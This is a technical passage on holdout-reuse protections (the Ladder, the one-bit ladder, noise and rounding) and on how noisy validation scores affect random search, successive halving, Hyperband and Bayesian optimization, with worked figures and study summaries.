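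η + √( ( (1/η + 2)·ln(4k/η) + 1 + ln(1/β) ) / (2n) )

of the true score of the best candidate so far. A wide margin makes the first term large, and a narrow one makes the second term large. The best compromise has an error of order (log k / n)^(1/3). Without its constants that expression is 11 points for 1,000 queries on 5,000 examples. With the constants, the limit is about 20 points, at a margin of 6.5 points. A margin of one point gives 37.

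A search that ignored every gain below 6.5 points would be impractical, and Blum and Hardt acknowledged that any fixed margin is hard to choose in advance. They therefore proposed a parameter-free version, which sets a new margin for each candidate. The margin is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences in loss between candidate and incumbent, and n is the number of examples. This is one standard error of the paired comparison. For two classifiers that disagree on 4% of 5,000 examples, the margin is 0.28 points, so a lead of 0.16 points (0.9436 against 0.9420) is not enough to replace the incumbent. The rule amounts to a significance test at about the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call this use of the test heuristic because the rule applies it many times without correction and to candidates that depend on the holdout. Their theorem does not cover the parameter-free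 version.

Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free Ladder with a majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, adapting the attacker to combine only the guesses that set a new best score. The resulting bias was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of that many random guesses. With 5,000 labels and 1,000 guesses, that would be about 2.3 percentage points, compared with the 14 that exact scores allow. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker collects only a handful of useful guesses.

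The other test measured how much the Ladder changed rankings. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 3,600 public labels and 8,400 private ones. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped two submissions on the private leaderboard and reordered three on the public one. These changes were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The public leader differed significantly from only two of the next nine submissions on the private data, after correction for multiple comparisons.

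The replay shows that the Ladder ranks finished submissions about as well as the ordinary leaderboard does. It could not show much protection against overfitting, because the competition had seen little of it. It also could not show how much the Ladder would hinder a search, because the teams had already chosen their submissions with the help of Kaggle's nearly exact scores.

### Why a Ladder-like rule is hard to avoid

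Zheng considered alternatives to the Ladder and concluded that something like it is inevitable. The majority-vote attack defeats any leaderboard that shows the score of every submission, so a leaderboard should respond only to a new best. Showing exact ranks instead of scores does not help, because an attacker with two accounts can submit a guess from one, change a single answer, and submit the result from the other. A change of rank shows whether the new answer was right. By alternating between the accounts, the attacker can eventually learn every label. A leaderboard must therefore also respond only in coarse steps, which makes it essentially the Ladder.

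The argument covers deterministic rules. Adding random noise also blurs the scores, but the proven bound on its error grows as a power of k, while the Ladder's grows only with the logarithm of k.

Zheng also found that releasing the best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η, needs no separate margin, because a new score must already be about half a step higher to change the result. For this simpler rule, Zheng's count of transcripts gives a limit of about 16 points in the 5,000-example case. Zheng's rule of thumb is that a precision of 0.1 takes 1,000 examples and 0.01 takes a million, but with the constants and 1,000 queries included, the same bound requires about 15 million examples for 0.01.

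The limit assumes one account per participant. With M accounts it grows as the cube root of M, because each account has its own transcript. The same growth applies if an operator runs ten agents in parallel, gives each its own incumbent and lets them share results, so the limit would rise from 16 points to about 32. Using one incumbent for all ten agents avoids the increase.

The parameter-free version has its own weakness because its margin shrinks when two candidates are nearly identical. If they disagree on D examples, the margin is about √D/n. Zheng exploited this by starting with a guess that is half ones and half zeros and swapping a one and a zero in each submission. A swap that corrects two answers gains 2/n against a margin of 1.41/n, so the Ladder releases the new score. (Correcting one answer gains exactly 1/n, which equals the margin and fails.) An honest search could trigger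 the same weakness by accident if it tunes something that changes only a few predictions at a time, such as a decision cutoff. A minimum margin would prevent this.

### The Ladder on small datasets

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, studied the Ladder for biomedical challenges, which may have only a few hundred patients. Their version used the same paired test but with an adjustable significance level. It withstood an attacker who submitted a one-feature model for every feature and then combined the best. It failed against an attacker who worked in rounds, each time keeping the feature that caused the last improvement and trying to add each of the others. With 120 simulated samples split three ways and 1,000 useless features, ten rounds brought the public leaderboard error down to about 0.4, although the expected error on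 new data was about 1.

This attack should worry anyone running a keep-if-better loop, because adding one feature at a time and keeping what helps is an ordinary way to build a model. The proposed remedy, LadderBoot, resamples the holdout b times with replacement and releases the average of the b scores. The released score varies a little from query to query, so the attacker can no longer see exactly where it jumped. In a simulation, 10 resamplings hid the jumps, but 100 and 1,000 left them visible. LadderBoot also replaces the paired test with a resampling test that works for measures such as correlation, which are not averages over examples.

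The noise from resampling equals the sampling error divided by √b, so it depends on the size of the holdout. For 5,000 examples, 94% accuracy and b = 10, it is about 0.11 percentage points. Because LadderBoot draws a new sample for each reply, an attacker can average the noise away by resubmitting. Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend rejecting duplicate submissions or limiting their number.

### The one-bit ladder

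Bertran and colleagues reduce the reply to a yes or no. The scoring program stores the best holdout score so far but doesn't reveal it. If a candidate beats that score, the program returns "improved" and stores the new one. The rule stops after a fixed number of queries or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first. The published rule has no margin, so a candidate at 0.9436 gets "improved" against an incumbent at 0.9420.

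Dwork and colleagues had already analysed yes-or-no answers in a method called SparseValidate. A transcript of yes and no answers with few yeses is fully described by where the yeses fall. In the one-bit ladder the first candidate always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement in at most k queries there are at most

N_j = (k − 1 choose j − 1)

transcripts. Inserting N_j into the counting formula, with the 5% failure chance shared equally among the improvements, gives the limit at each improvement. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements. On 5,000 examples the limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh.

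These figures are far better than the fixed-margin Ladder's error of order (log k / n)^(1/3), mostly because the operator caps improvements and releases no numbers. The query budgets also differ, since the 2.4 and 4.7 points hold for 50 queries and the Ladder's 20 points for 1,000, but this explains little of the gap. With 1,000 queries, the one-bit limit is still 2.4 points at the first improvement and rises to 6.4 at the seventh. With 50 queries, the Ladder's limit is still about 18 points. If the operator allowed 20 improvements in 1,000 queries, the one-bit limit at the twentieth would be about 10 points.

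The cap also limits how many labels a hostile search can recover. Without it, the search could start from a random guess, change one answer per query, and use each reply to determine whether the change was right. After 1,000 queries, it would have identified 1,000 of the 5,000 labels and could score 60%. With a cap of seven, it would gain a few examples at most. But the same cap allows an honest search only six accepted changes after its first candidate, and the language-model search in Gao and colleagues' system accepted seven.

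For yes-or-no accuracy, Bertran and colleagues also use an inequality that accounts for the lower variance of high scores. At 94% accuracy, it lowers the limits for 50 queries from 2.4 and 4.7 points to about 1.2 and 2.5. For 1,000 queries, it gives a limit of about 3.5 points at the seventh improvement. These limits apply only to candidates that the rule accepted, so they don't show whether the search rejected a better one.

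| Rule | Setting | Proven limit, 5,000 examples and 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed in advance | exact scores | 3.3 points |
| Noisy score | 9 points of noise | 45 points |
| Rounded score | step of 1 point | 68 points |
| Thresholdout | width of 3.6 points, six corrections | 96 points plus the threshold, for one answer |
| Ladder, fixed margin | margin of 6.5 points | 20 points |
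| Ladder, parameter-free | one standard error | none |
| One-bit ladder | seven improvements | 2.4 to 6.4 points |

### How each protection distorts a score

The proven limits describe the protection. What the search loses depends on the kind of error that each rule introduces.

Added noise randomly raises or lowers each score, which sometimes reverses the order of two candidates. If one classifier scores 0.16 points above another and each score gets one point of noise, the worse one comes out ahead about 45% of the time. But the errors are centred on zero, so they largely cancel across many candidates, and a search that fits a trend through its scores can still detect it. Averaging repeated queries also reduces the noise, which helps the search and weakens the protection to the same extent.

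Rounding gives the same candidate the same score every time, so a search gains nothing by resubmitting it. Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them tie. With a step of one point, two classifiers 0.16 points apart get different rounded scores only about 16% of the time. When they tie, a search that requires a strict increase rejects the better candidate. A search that accepts equal scores can drift, because it also accepts candidates up to a full step worse.

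A threshold hides losses as well as small gains. With a margin of half a point, the Ladder returns the same result for a candidate 0.4 points better than the incumbent and one 30 points worse, so the search cannot tell which came close. When the Ladder releases a new score, the error is at most half a rounding step, apart from any luck that helped the candidate pass.

### What speaks for each choice

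Adding noise suits a search that uses the size of every score and makes a limited number of queries. Rounding suits an operator who wants reproducible results and mainly needs to stop a search from acting on digits smaller than the sampling error. Rounding alone offers little protection against a long adaptive search. Thresholdout suits cases where training and holdout scores normally agree, as they do for simple models with plenty of data, because nearly all queries then leave its budget untouched.

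The Ladder suits a long search in which only new records matter and all candidates compete with a single incumbent. The one-bit ladder has the smallest proven error and suits a proposer that needs little guidance from the size of the score. Bertran and colleagues found that research agents lost little or nothing with it. An operator who needs only the winner at the end can use private selection, which reveals the winning candidate but not the scores.

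The proofs require much stricter settings than people use. For 5,000 examples and 1,000 queries, the proofs require nine points of noise or a 6.5-point margin, and mature models rarely gain that much from a single change. The parameter-free Ladder uses a margin of one standard error, and Dwork and colleagues ran Thresholdout with a lower threshold and less noise than its proof needs. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides both a practical setting and the theory to judge it by. Its system, VALVE, lets a coding agent collect written lessons from the tasks it has worked on. VALVE accepts new lessons only if they raise the success rate on a fixed panel of 50 tasks by at least two points. With three attempts per task, that is three more successes in 150 attempts.

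The two-point margin allows at most 50 accepted updates, which makes a counting proof possible. By the paper's formula, with its assumed variance and 100 decisions, the measured gain of the first accepted update could still exceed its real gain by about 14 points. Proving that the update does no harm would need a margin of about 14 points instead of two, or about 1,300 tasks instead of 50. Even so, over twelve runs of roughly 1,000 tasks each, the average drop from peak to final performance was 1.5 points with the gate, compared with 6.1 for a system that accepted every proposal, and the average final gain was 14.9 points instead of 0.9. These results support having a gate but do not show that two points is the right margin.

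The proofs are strict because they cover searches that deliberately overfit, which ordinary searches don't do. Zheng knew of no attack that does as much damage as the Ladder's limit allows, so that limit may also be loose. Rogers and colleagues offer a compromise called Guess and Check. The operator guesses a score and an error bar by any convenient method, then checks the guess on a reserved part of the holdout. If the guess passes, the search receives it. If it fails, the search receives a rounded score from the reserved part, and later guesses face a stricter check. The guarantee therefore weakens only when a guess fails, and in their experiments it was far tighter than the worst-case limits for noise.

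## The cost to random search and successive halving

The proven limits cover how far a protected score can be from the true score. An operator also needs to know how much worse the search's final candidate becomes. This is easiest to calculate for random search, which uses its scores only once, to pick that candidate.

### Picking the best of K noisy scores

Suppose a random search trains K candidates whose true scores are roughly normal with standard deviation s (the *spread*), and each protected score includes an independent error with standard deviation e (the *noise*). The protected scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). On average, the highest of them lies κ_K√(s² + e²) above the mean, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for 16 draws and 2.51 for 100).

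Part of the winner's lead is luck. True differences between candidates supply a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in the observed scores, and with normal distributions the same fraction of an observed lead is real, on average. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected advantage over an average candidate:

expected true gain = s × κ_K × s / √(s² + e²)

With 16 candidates and exact scores, a spread of one point gives a gain of 1.77 points. One point of noise reduces the gain to 1.77 / √2, or 1.25 points. The winner's observed lead is 2.50 points, so half of it is due to noise. To get back to a true gain of 1.77 points, the search needs a κ_K of 2.50, which means training about 100 candidates, six times as many.

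| Noise ÷ spread | Share of the gain kept | Gain from 16 candidates, in spreads | Candidates needed to match 16 with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 1.71 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 1.58 | 26 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.25 | about 100 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.79 | about 15,000 |

The last column rises so fast because κ_K grows very slowly with K. Adding candidates is a reasonable way to compensate for noise up to about half the spread, but it is hopeless when the noise is twice the spread.

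Only errors that differ between candidates count towards e, since a shared error moves every score together. If two classifiers disagree on 4% of 5,000 examples, their measured difference has an error of 0.28 points, or 0.20 points for each classifier. At a spread of one point, a search over 16 such candidates would gain 1.73 points with exact scores and 1.24 with one point of added noise, so the protection reduces the gain by about half a point. The reduction is smaller when luck already plays a large part. If the operator plans to retrain the winner, and training seeds contribute one point of error, another point of added noise lowers the gain from 1.25 to 1.02.

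The spread between candidates is easy to overestimate. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a large study of tuning for control tasks, found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of its algorithm–dataset pairs. Among the best configurations, scores were much closer together. A spread measured over a whole search therefore includes many poor candidates that noise could never make look good. Suppose half of 16 candidates fail outright and the other eight have a spread of half a point. With one point of noise, the search's gain over an average working candidate is only 45% of what it would be without noise, though the spread across all 16 may be ten points or more.

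Rounding reduces the gain from a search by more than its variance suggests. Rounding scores in steps of one point adds an error of 0.29 points, and the formula then predicts a gain of 1.70 points from 16 candidates with a spread of one point. A direct calculation, with ties broken at random, gives 1.63. The gain is smaller because candidates become rarer towards the top of the range, so a candidate in the highest occupied step is more likely to lie near the bottom of that step than the top.

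The one-bit ladder does not affect the result of random search until it reaches its cap. The last candidate to receive "improved" has the best holdout score, and random search requires no other information. When K candidates arrive in random order, a new best appears an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K times, which is 4.5 for 50 candidates and 7.5 for 1,000. A cap of seven improvements would stop a search of 1,000 candidates early more often than not. The fixed-margin Ladder has no such cap, but its rounding and margin can together leave the search with a candidate up to one and a half margins below the best holdout score.

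Protection also has little overfitting to prevent in random search, because the 3.3-point limit for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance already applies. The same reasoning applies to Hyperband, which draws its candidates without looking at scores. Its 143 candidates, each with up to five lengths of training, give at most 607 different models, for which the limit is 3.2 points. Added noise can be worthwhile only if something outside the search reacts to the scores, such as an engineer who narrows the ranges and reruns the search, or if the holdout examples are confidential.

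### How errors accumulate over cuts

In successive halving, the best candidate has to survive every cut. If its chance of surviving each cut is 90%, it survives three cuts 73% of the time. Reducing 81 candidates to one by keeping a third each time takes four cuts, which lowers the figure to 66%.

Successive halving is usually most likely to drop the better of two candidates at the first cut, because brief training has done little to separate them. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of one point, a candidate that is truly one point ahead of a rival ranks below it 24% of the time. If the lead is only 0.3 points after a short first run, the order is wrong 42% of the time.

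The position of the cut matters too. Suppose the first trials of 81 candidates produce a spread of half a point. The best candidate is then about 1.2 points above the average. When the search keeps a third, the cut line lies 0.43 standard deviations of the observed scores above the average, and the best candidate fails if its own error carries it below that line. With so many candidates the line itself barely moves, so the normal distribution gives approximate chances of survival:

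| Noise on each score | Keep a third | Keep half | Keep two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 point | 77% | 89% | 96% |
| 2 points | 57% | 73% | 85% |

These figures assume that the best candidate after full training is also the best after brief training. Some candidates start slowly, and a cut can remove them even when the scores are exact.

If early and final scores tend to agree, a noisy cut does no worse on average than discarding candidates at random. Successive halving can therefore stay ahead of random search under quite heavy noise, because it scores many more candidates for the same training. With a maximum of 81 units of training per candidate, a run that starts with 81 candidates uses 405 units, enough to train five random candidates in full. Suppose the spread among candidates is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 point at the four cuts, early rankings would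 be right without noise, and each score carries two points of noise. By a rough calculation, halving then gains about one point over an average candidate, and random search gains about half a point. This comparison favors halving because real early rankings are often wrong even without noise. It also assumes that both searches receive equally noisy scores, which privacy rules may prevent.

Rounding can leave many candidates tied at the cutoff. If the scores of the same 81 candidates, with a spread of half a point, are rounded to whole points and their average falls on a whole number, about 55 of them receive the same score, with 13 above and 13 below. The search needs 27 survivors, so it has to fill 14 places from the 55 tied candidates. Software that fills them in order of submission gives the earliest candidates an advantage unrelated to quality. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) uses a tournament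 to tune one exponent in the training of generative models, and states in advance that an exact tie goes to the smaller exponent. Without a reason for such a preference, the operator should break ties at random or let every tied candidate through. Letting them all through here would leave 68 survivors, and the second round would need two and a half times as much compute.

Threshold rules don't suit successive halving. Every candidate that fails to set a new best gets the same reply, so the search would have to choose its other survivors by chance.

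### The Sequential Halving bound

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) analyses a closely related algorithm, Sequential Halving. A *multi-armed bandit* is a choice among options, called arms, that each return a noisy reward when tried. Here an arm is a candidate and a reward is one protected score. Sequential Halving divides n scorings equally among log₂K rounds. In each round it scores the surviving candidates equally often, then discards the worse half.

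Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, state the guarantee as follows. If Δᵢ is the gap in true score between the best candidate and the one ranked i-th, then

P[ best candidate lost ] ≤ 3 log₂K × exp( −n / (8 H₂ log₂K) ), where H₂ = max over i ≥ 2 of i / Δᵢ²

H₂ measures how hard it is to identify the best candidate. It is larger when rivals score close to the best, especially when there are many of them. Suppose two of 16 candidates trail the best by one point (0.01) and the other 13 trail by five. H₂ is then 3 / 0.01² = 30,000. If all 15 rivals trailed by one point, H₂ would be 160,000, and the search would need over five times as many scorings for the same guarantee.

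Noise doesn't appear in this formula because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1, whose variance can't exceed 1/4. Lalitha and colleagues prove a version that includes it, for normally distributed errors. With the same noise variance e² for every candidate, and a gap of Δ between the best and the second best, it becomes

P[ best candidate lost ] ≤ 2 log₂K × exp( −n Δ² / (4 K e² log₂K) )

The bound depends on n and e only through the ratio n/e². Doubling the noise therefore requires four times as many scorings, and adding noise as large as the existing error requires twice as many. With 16 candidates, a one-point gap and one point of noise, keeping the chance of losing the best candidate to 5% requires about 1,300 scorings, or 20 for each candidate in the first round and 162 for each of the last two. The bound is conservative, so how it scales matters more than the absolute figure.

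An operator can't always run that many scorings, however. If a fixed privacy budget covers the whole search, every additional scoring requires more noise on all of them. Under the simple composition rule, the noise's standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of scorings, while averaging reduces it only by the square root of that number. Ten times as many scorings would therefore leave each candidate's average about three times noisier. Under the sharper composition rule, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the number of scorings, so averaging only cancels the added noise.

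The formula also concerns finding the single best candidate, a stricter goal than most operators have. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, analysed the chance that the same algorithm returns a candidate within some tolerance of the best. Their measure of difficulty divides by the number of candidates within half the tolerance of the best, so a large group of good candidates makes the problem easier. Suppose four of 16 candidates lie within 0.2 points of each other and the rest are two points behind. The difficulty is about 1,000,000 for identifying the best candidate and about 10,000 for finding one within a point of it. They also proved that expected regret shrinks in proportion to √(K/n) in the worst case, so halving it takes four times as many scorings.

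Neither result covers the usual way of tuning a model, in which each round trains the surviving candidates for longer. The theory assumes that a candidate's true score stays fixed and that each new observation has an independent error. Sampling error is not independent when a holdout is reused, and repeated scoring cannot correct a ranking that would change with more training.

### The Kuo study

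*On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022; presented at a conference in 2023) reports the most direct experiment on tuning with noisy scores. Federated learning trains one model across many devices, such as phones, without collecting their data in one place. To score a candidate, the operator asks some of these devices, called clients, to test it on their own data and averages the results, so the score depends on which clients answer.

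The experiments used four datasets. CIFAR10 and FEMNIST contain labelled images and have 100 and 360 validation clients. Stack Overflow and Reddit contain text for next-word prediction and have about 3,700 and 10,000. The models were small two-layer networks with five hyperparameters to tune, including the server and client learning rates.

Kuo and colleagues compared random search and Hyperband with two model-based tuners. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a form of Bayesian optimization that models where good and bad settings have occurred and proposes settings more typical of the good ones. BOHB uses TPE to propose candidates and Hyperband to decide which to drop. Each tuner had 6,480 rounds of training and could use up to 405 on one candidate, so random search and TPE could train 16 candidates in full.

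#### Scores from only a few clients

With random search, scoring on a small sample of clients raised the median error of the chosen configuration by up to 8% on CIFAR10 and up to 2% on the other datasets. Sampling about 100 clients came close to the result of using all of them. A larger training budget helped only to an extent, and the gap between sampled and full evaluation widened as the search went on. This widening fits the best-of-K formula, in which noise removes a fixed share of a gain that grows with the number of candidates.

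Evaluating on only a sample of clients did more harm when the clients' data differed. Random search found better configurations from the same number of clients when Kuo and colleagues mixed the validation data so that all clients had similar examples. The mixing made no difference when every client took part.

Biased sampling harmed the search most. To imitate a network in which some devices respond more often, the sampling favored clients on which the current model already performed well. On CIFAR10, with few clients, the chosen configuration had an error rate of up to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Some poor configurations made no errors on a few clients, and the biased sampling kept selecting those clients. Repeating the evaluation would not average out this bias.

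#### Scores with privacy noise

To hide whether any one client took part, Kuo and colleagues added Laplace noise to each average accuracy. One client out of |S| can change the average by at most 1/|S|. A search that makes M evaluations and spends a total privacy budget of ε divides that budget equally, which gives each accuracy noise of scale

M / (ε|S|)

For M = 16, ε = 1 and 100 clients, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.16. Its standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 23 percentage points of accuracy. Even if the candidates' accuracies had a spread of ten points, the search would keep only about 40% of its noise-free gain.

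The experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. At ε = 1, with under 1% of clients taking part, random search did about as well as choosing hyperparameters at random. At ε = 0.1, it often failed on CIFAR10 with all 100 clients, and on the other datasets it needed at least 30% of the clients to avoid the same failure.

With 128 candidates and exact scores, extending the range of server learning rates from a factor of 10 to a factor of 10,000 improved the result. But with one client per score and ε = 10, the wider range could lead to a worse configuration, because it contains more bad candidates and heavy noise gives each of them some chance of being selected.

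#### Best without noise, worst with it

Kuo and colleagues then ran all four tuners with 1% of the clients and ε = 100, a loose privacy setting, and repeated each run eight times. On every dataset, the best method without noise was either Hyperband or BOHB, and that same method became the worst with noise, in several cases doing no better than random guessing. Noise hurt random search and TPE less.

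Kuo and colleagues blame the many early, low-quality evaluations that Hyperband and BOHB rely on, which leave these methods little room for more error. The privacy mechanism probably contributed at least as much. For methods that select candidates round by round, it adds noise of scale 2Tk/(ε|S|), where T is the number of scoring rounds and k is the number of candidates that survive the round. On Hyperband's usual schedule, with 15 scoring rounds and 27 survivors from the largest first cut, the scale is 810/(ε|S|), compared with 16/(ε|S|) for random search with 16 candidates. Hyperband's first cut therefore gets about 50 times as much noise, when the candidates differ least.

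| Dataset | Clients per score (1%) | Noise on a random-search score | Noise at Hyperband's largest first cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1 | 23 points | 1,150 points |
| FEMNIST | about 4 | 6 points | 290 points |
| Stack Overflow | about 37 | 0.6 points | 31 points |
| Reddit | about 99 | 0.2 points | 12 points |

These are standard deviations calculated from the formulas, and accuracy spans only 100 points. On Reddit, random search received nearly exact scores, while Hyperband made its first cut using scores that were almost all noise. The reversal is therefore strong evidence against Hyperband under that privacy accounting, but weaker evidence against it when both methods get equally noisy scores.

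Kuo and colleagues say that they chose a simple baseline mechanism and that better algorithms could reduce the noise. Simply dividing the budget equally among Hyperband's 206 scorings gives a noise scale of 206/(ε|S|), a quarter of the baseline's at the first cut. Reporting only the winner can reduce the noise further.

An ordinary holdout is also much easier to protect than a set of clients, because one example among 5,000 can change the accuracy by 0.02 points, while one client among 100 can change it by a point. At ε = 1, the random-search formula gives noise of about 0.45 points on each of 16 scores from 5,000 examples. The round-by-round formula for Hyperband still gives 23 points of noise at the first cut.

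The comparison of the four tuners included both sampling and privacy noise, so it can't separate their effects. The final error was computed on all validation clients, including those used to score configurations during the search, so the study measures lost progress and provides little evidence about overfitting. Hyperband and BOHB lost even though the budget excluded evaluation time, which favored them.

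#### Tuning on other data

In the study's remedy, the operator runs random search on public data, picks the best configuration, and trains one model with it on the clients. Noise can't affect the choice because the clients never score any configurations.

Tuning on public data worked well when the tasks were alike. Good hyperparameters transferred between the two image datasets and between the two text datasets, and tuning on the matching public data was competitive with using exact scores on the clients' own data. Tuning on a badly matched dataset could be worse than picking hyperparameters at random, but as the noise increased, even a poor match became better than the noisy scores. At ε = 1 and 1% of clients, an image model did better when tuned on Stack Overflow text than on its own noisy scores.

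An operator with a small holdout could do the equivalent by searching on a larger public dataset for the same kind of task and keeping the holdout for a final comparison. The method transfers hyperparameters, and Kuo and colleagues did not test whether code written by an agent for one dataset would transfer in the same way.

Labelling errors in validation data can be less harmful than added noise, which changes the order of the candidates. *crowd-hpo* (2025), which studies tuning with labels from crowdworkers, cites the Kuo result but also a 2021 proof that validation accuracy remains a reliable guide under common patterns of labelling error. These errors lower every candidate's accuracy but leave the order largely intact.

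### Cutting candidates with less damage

Recent work gives mixed evidence on whether pruning helps, even without added noise. *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026) compared eight tuning methods for software that follows objects through video. Two of them, BOHB and random search with Hyperband, dropped candidates early after scoring them on subsets of the scenes. They processed about 1,530 scenes in total, against 2,500 for methods that scored all 100 candidates in full, and finished with the two lowest scores of the eight. Part of the difference may come from the smaller budget. But another method that used subsets, and changed one setting at a time, scored higher than the methods that ran in full, with about half the computation. Subsets were evidently usable, so the problem may be how Hyperband used them.

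An operator can skip the first cut by starting with 27 random candidates instead of 81. This lowers the expected best from 2.43 spreads above average to 2.00. The first cut could have gained at most that difference of 0.43 spreads, and noise reduces the gain. Skipping the cut also saves a fifth of the training and reduces the number of scorings from 121 to 40. If a fixed privacy budget is split equally among scorings, each score then gets a third of the noise.

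Keeping more candidates at each cut is safer but takes more training. A search that keeps half of its candidates at each cut and triples the training for each one left goes from 81 candidates to 40, 20, 10 and 5. It needs about two and a half times as much training as a search that keeps a third. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) lets the user adjust the share of candidates stopped, with successive halving as a special case, and ranks candidates by their predicted final performance.

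In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether predicting learning curves helps successive halving keep slow starters. They used a click-prediction dataset and several kinds of neural network. The predictive version was competitive, but ordinary successive halving did at least as well when given the extra resources, because the prediction model needed some fully trained candidates to learn from. They suggest that existing learning curves could remove this need.

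An operator can also use data to choose when to make the first cut. *Timestep Weighting* replays recorded training runs for robot control and tries a first cut at nine points between 2% and 50% of the full budget, as well as a search with no cuts. Replaying takes almost no compute once the full runs exist, and an operator can add noise to the recorded scores during the replay. The paper's live tournaments keep two of four candidates after a quarter of the training and one after half.

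Ordinary successive halving discards a fixed share of candidates each round, however close their scores are. A rule with a confidence band discards a candidate only when its score is clearly worse. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026), which uses halving to allocate computation when designing small antibody fragments, sets this band to zero, so it always cuts the bottom half. It spends an equal budget in every round because its experiments suggested that this copes better with differences in the quality of the starting candidates. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) keeps a fixed budget but cuts by confidence level, which guards against errors when some candidates have much noisier scores than others.

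When noise differs between candidates, the noisier ones should be scored more often. Lalitha and colleagues score each candidate in proportion to its variance, so one with twice the standard deviation gets four times the scorings and all the averages are equally precise. This beat earlier methods in most of their experiments. If the operator doesn't know the variances, their algorithm first estimates them by scoring each surviving candidate about 13 times per round (at a 5% failure setting). That is practical for a finished model with random behavior, but not for one that needs retraining each time.

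How effort is divided between rounds also matters. *Sequential Halving* gives each round the same total effort, but *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) showed that the best division depends on how many candidates are nearly as good as the best one. The paper's adjustable rule beat Sequential Halving in many of its tests, and a broad range of settings worked.

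A search can also reuse scores that it would otherwise discard. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) ranks candidates on all their observations so far instead of only those from the latest round, and makes its final choice among all candidates, including those it cut earlier. If the number of scorings per candidate doubles each round, from one to eight over four rounds, each candidate left in the last round is judged on 15 observations instead of eight, which lowers the noise by about 27%. This works when every round measures the same finished object, such as an agent tested on more tasks. It would mislead a search that trains models further between rounds, because the earlier scores measure weaker versions of the models.

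*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) uses two further precautions in a search for better *harnesses*, the software that surrounds a language model and turns it into an agent. Every surviving candidate runs on the same new batch of tasks in each round, so differences in task difficulty cancel. The search also never eliminates the current harness before the end, so a new candidate with lucky early scores still has to beat it on the full set. Noise can still waste effort, but it is less likely to make the search replace a good harness with a worse one.

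Prior knowledge can reduce the number of scorings a search needs. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) starts successive halving with a belief about which candidates are likely to be good and stops a run once it has used enough budget given that belief. In its Hyperband test, searches with informative beliefs reached a regret of about 0.06 with a budget of 650 to 850 units, while those with uninformative or reversed beliefs used 1,000 to 1,100.

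Stopping an entire search early is less dependable. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) tested it on HEBO, a Bayesian optimizer, to see whether fewer evaluations on the validation data would give better models. Final test performance hardly changed in most runs, and it got worse nearly as often as it got better. Some searches stopped before they had found a good candidate.

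## The cost to Bayesian optimization

Random search and successive halving use scores only to rank candidates, while Bayesian optimization fits a model to the score values and uses it to choose the next candidate. Noise slows the model's learning and can make the rule that picks candidates choose poorly. The model can account for noise if the amount of noise is known, but rounded and thresholded scores violate its assumptions.

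### How the model allows for noise

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*. For every possible setting of the hyperparameters, it holds a prediction of the score and an uncertainty, which together describe a normal distribution. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the scores of two settings should agree, usually less the further apart the settings are. After some scores have come in, the prediction for a setting x is

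prediction = k(x) · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ · v

where v lists the scores received, measured from the overall average, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of scored settings, and k(x) holds its values between x and each of them. The noise variance σ² enters only on the diagonal, through the identity matrix I. The model therefore assumes that every score carries an independent random error of the same size.

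For a single setting scored r times, the formula reduces to

estimate = average reading × s² / (s² + σ²/r)

where s is the spread of true scores that the model expects before it sees any. Suppose candidates average 0.9400, and the spread and the noise are both one point. A single reading of 0.9500 moves the estimate halfway, to 0.9450. Nine readings that average 0.9500 move it 0.9 of the way, to 0.9490. The remaining uncertainty is 0.71 points after one reading and 0.32 after nine. With exact scores, one reading would settle the matter.

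Noise also makes a score less informative about other settings. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the scores of two settings one length scale apart (the length scale is the distance over which scores stay similar) have a correlation of 0.61. An exact score at one setting moves the estimate at the other 0.61 of the way from the prior mean to that score. A noisy score moves it only 0.30 of the way if the noise variance equals the prior variance of the scores.

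However, the model can combine scores from neighbouring settings. Scoring nine nearly identical settings once each gives it almost as much information as scoring one setting nine times. This gives Bayesian optimization an advantage over random search, which ranks each candidate by its own score alone. The search can also still average out the noise when scores are stored, although each neighbour requires a training run.

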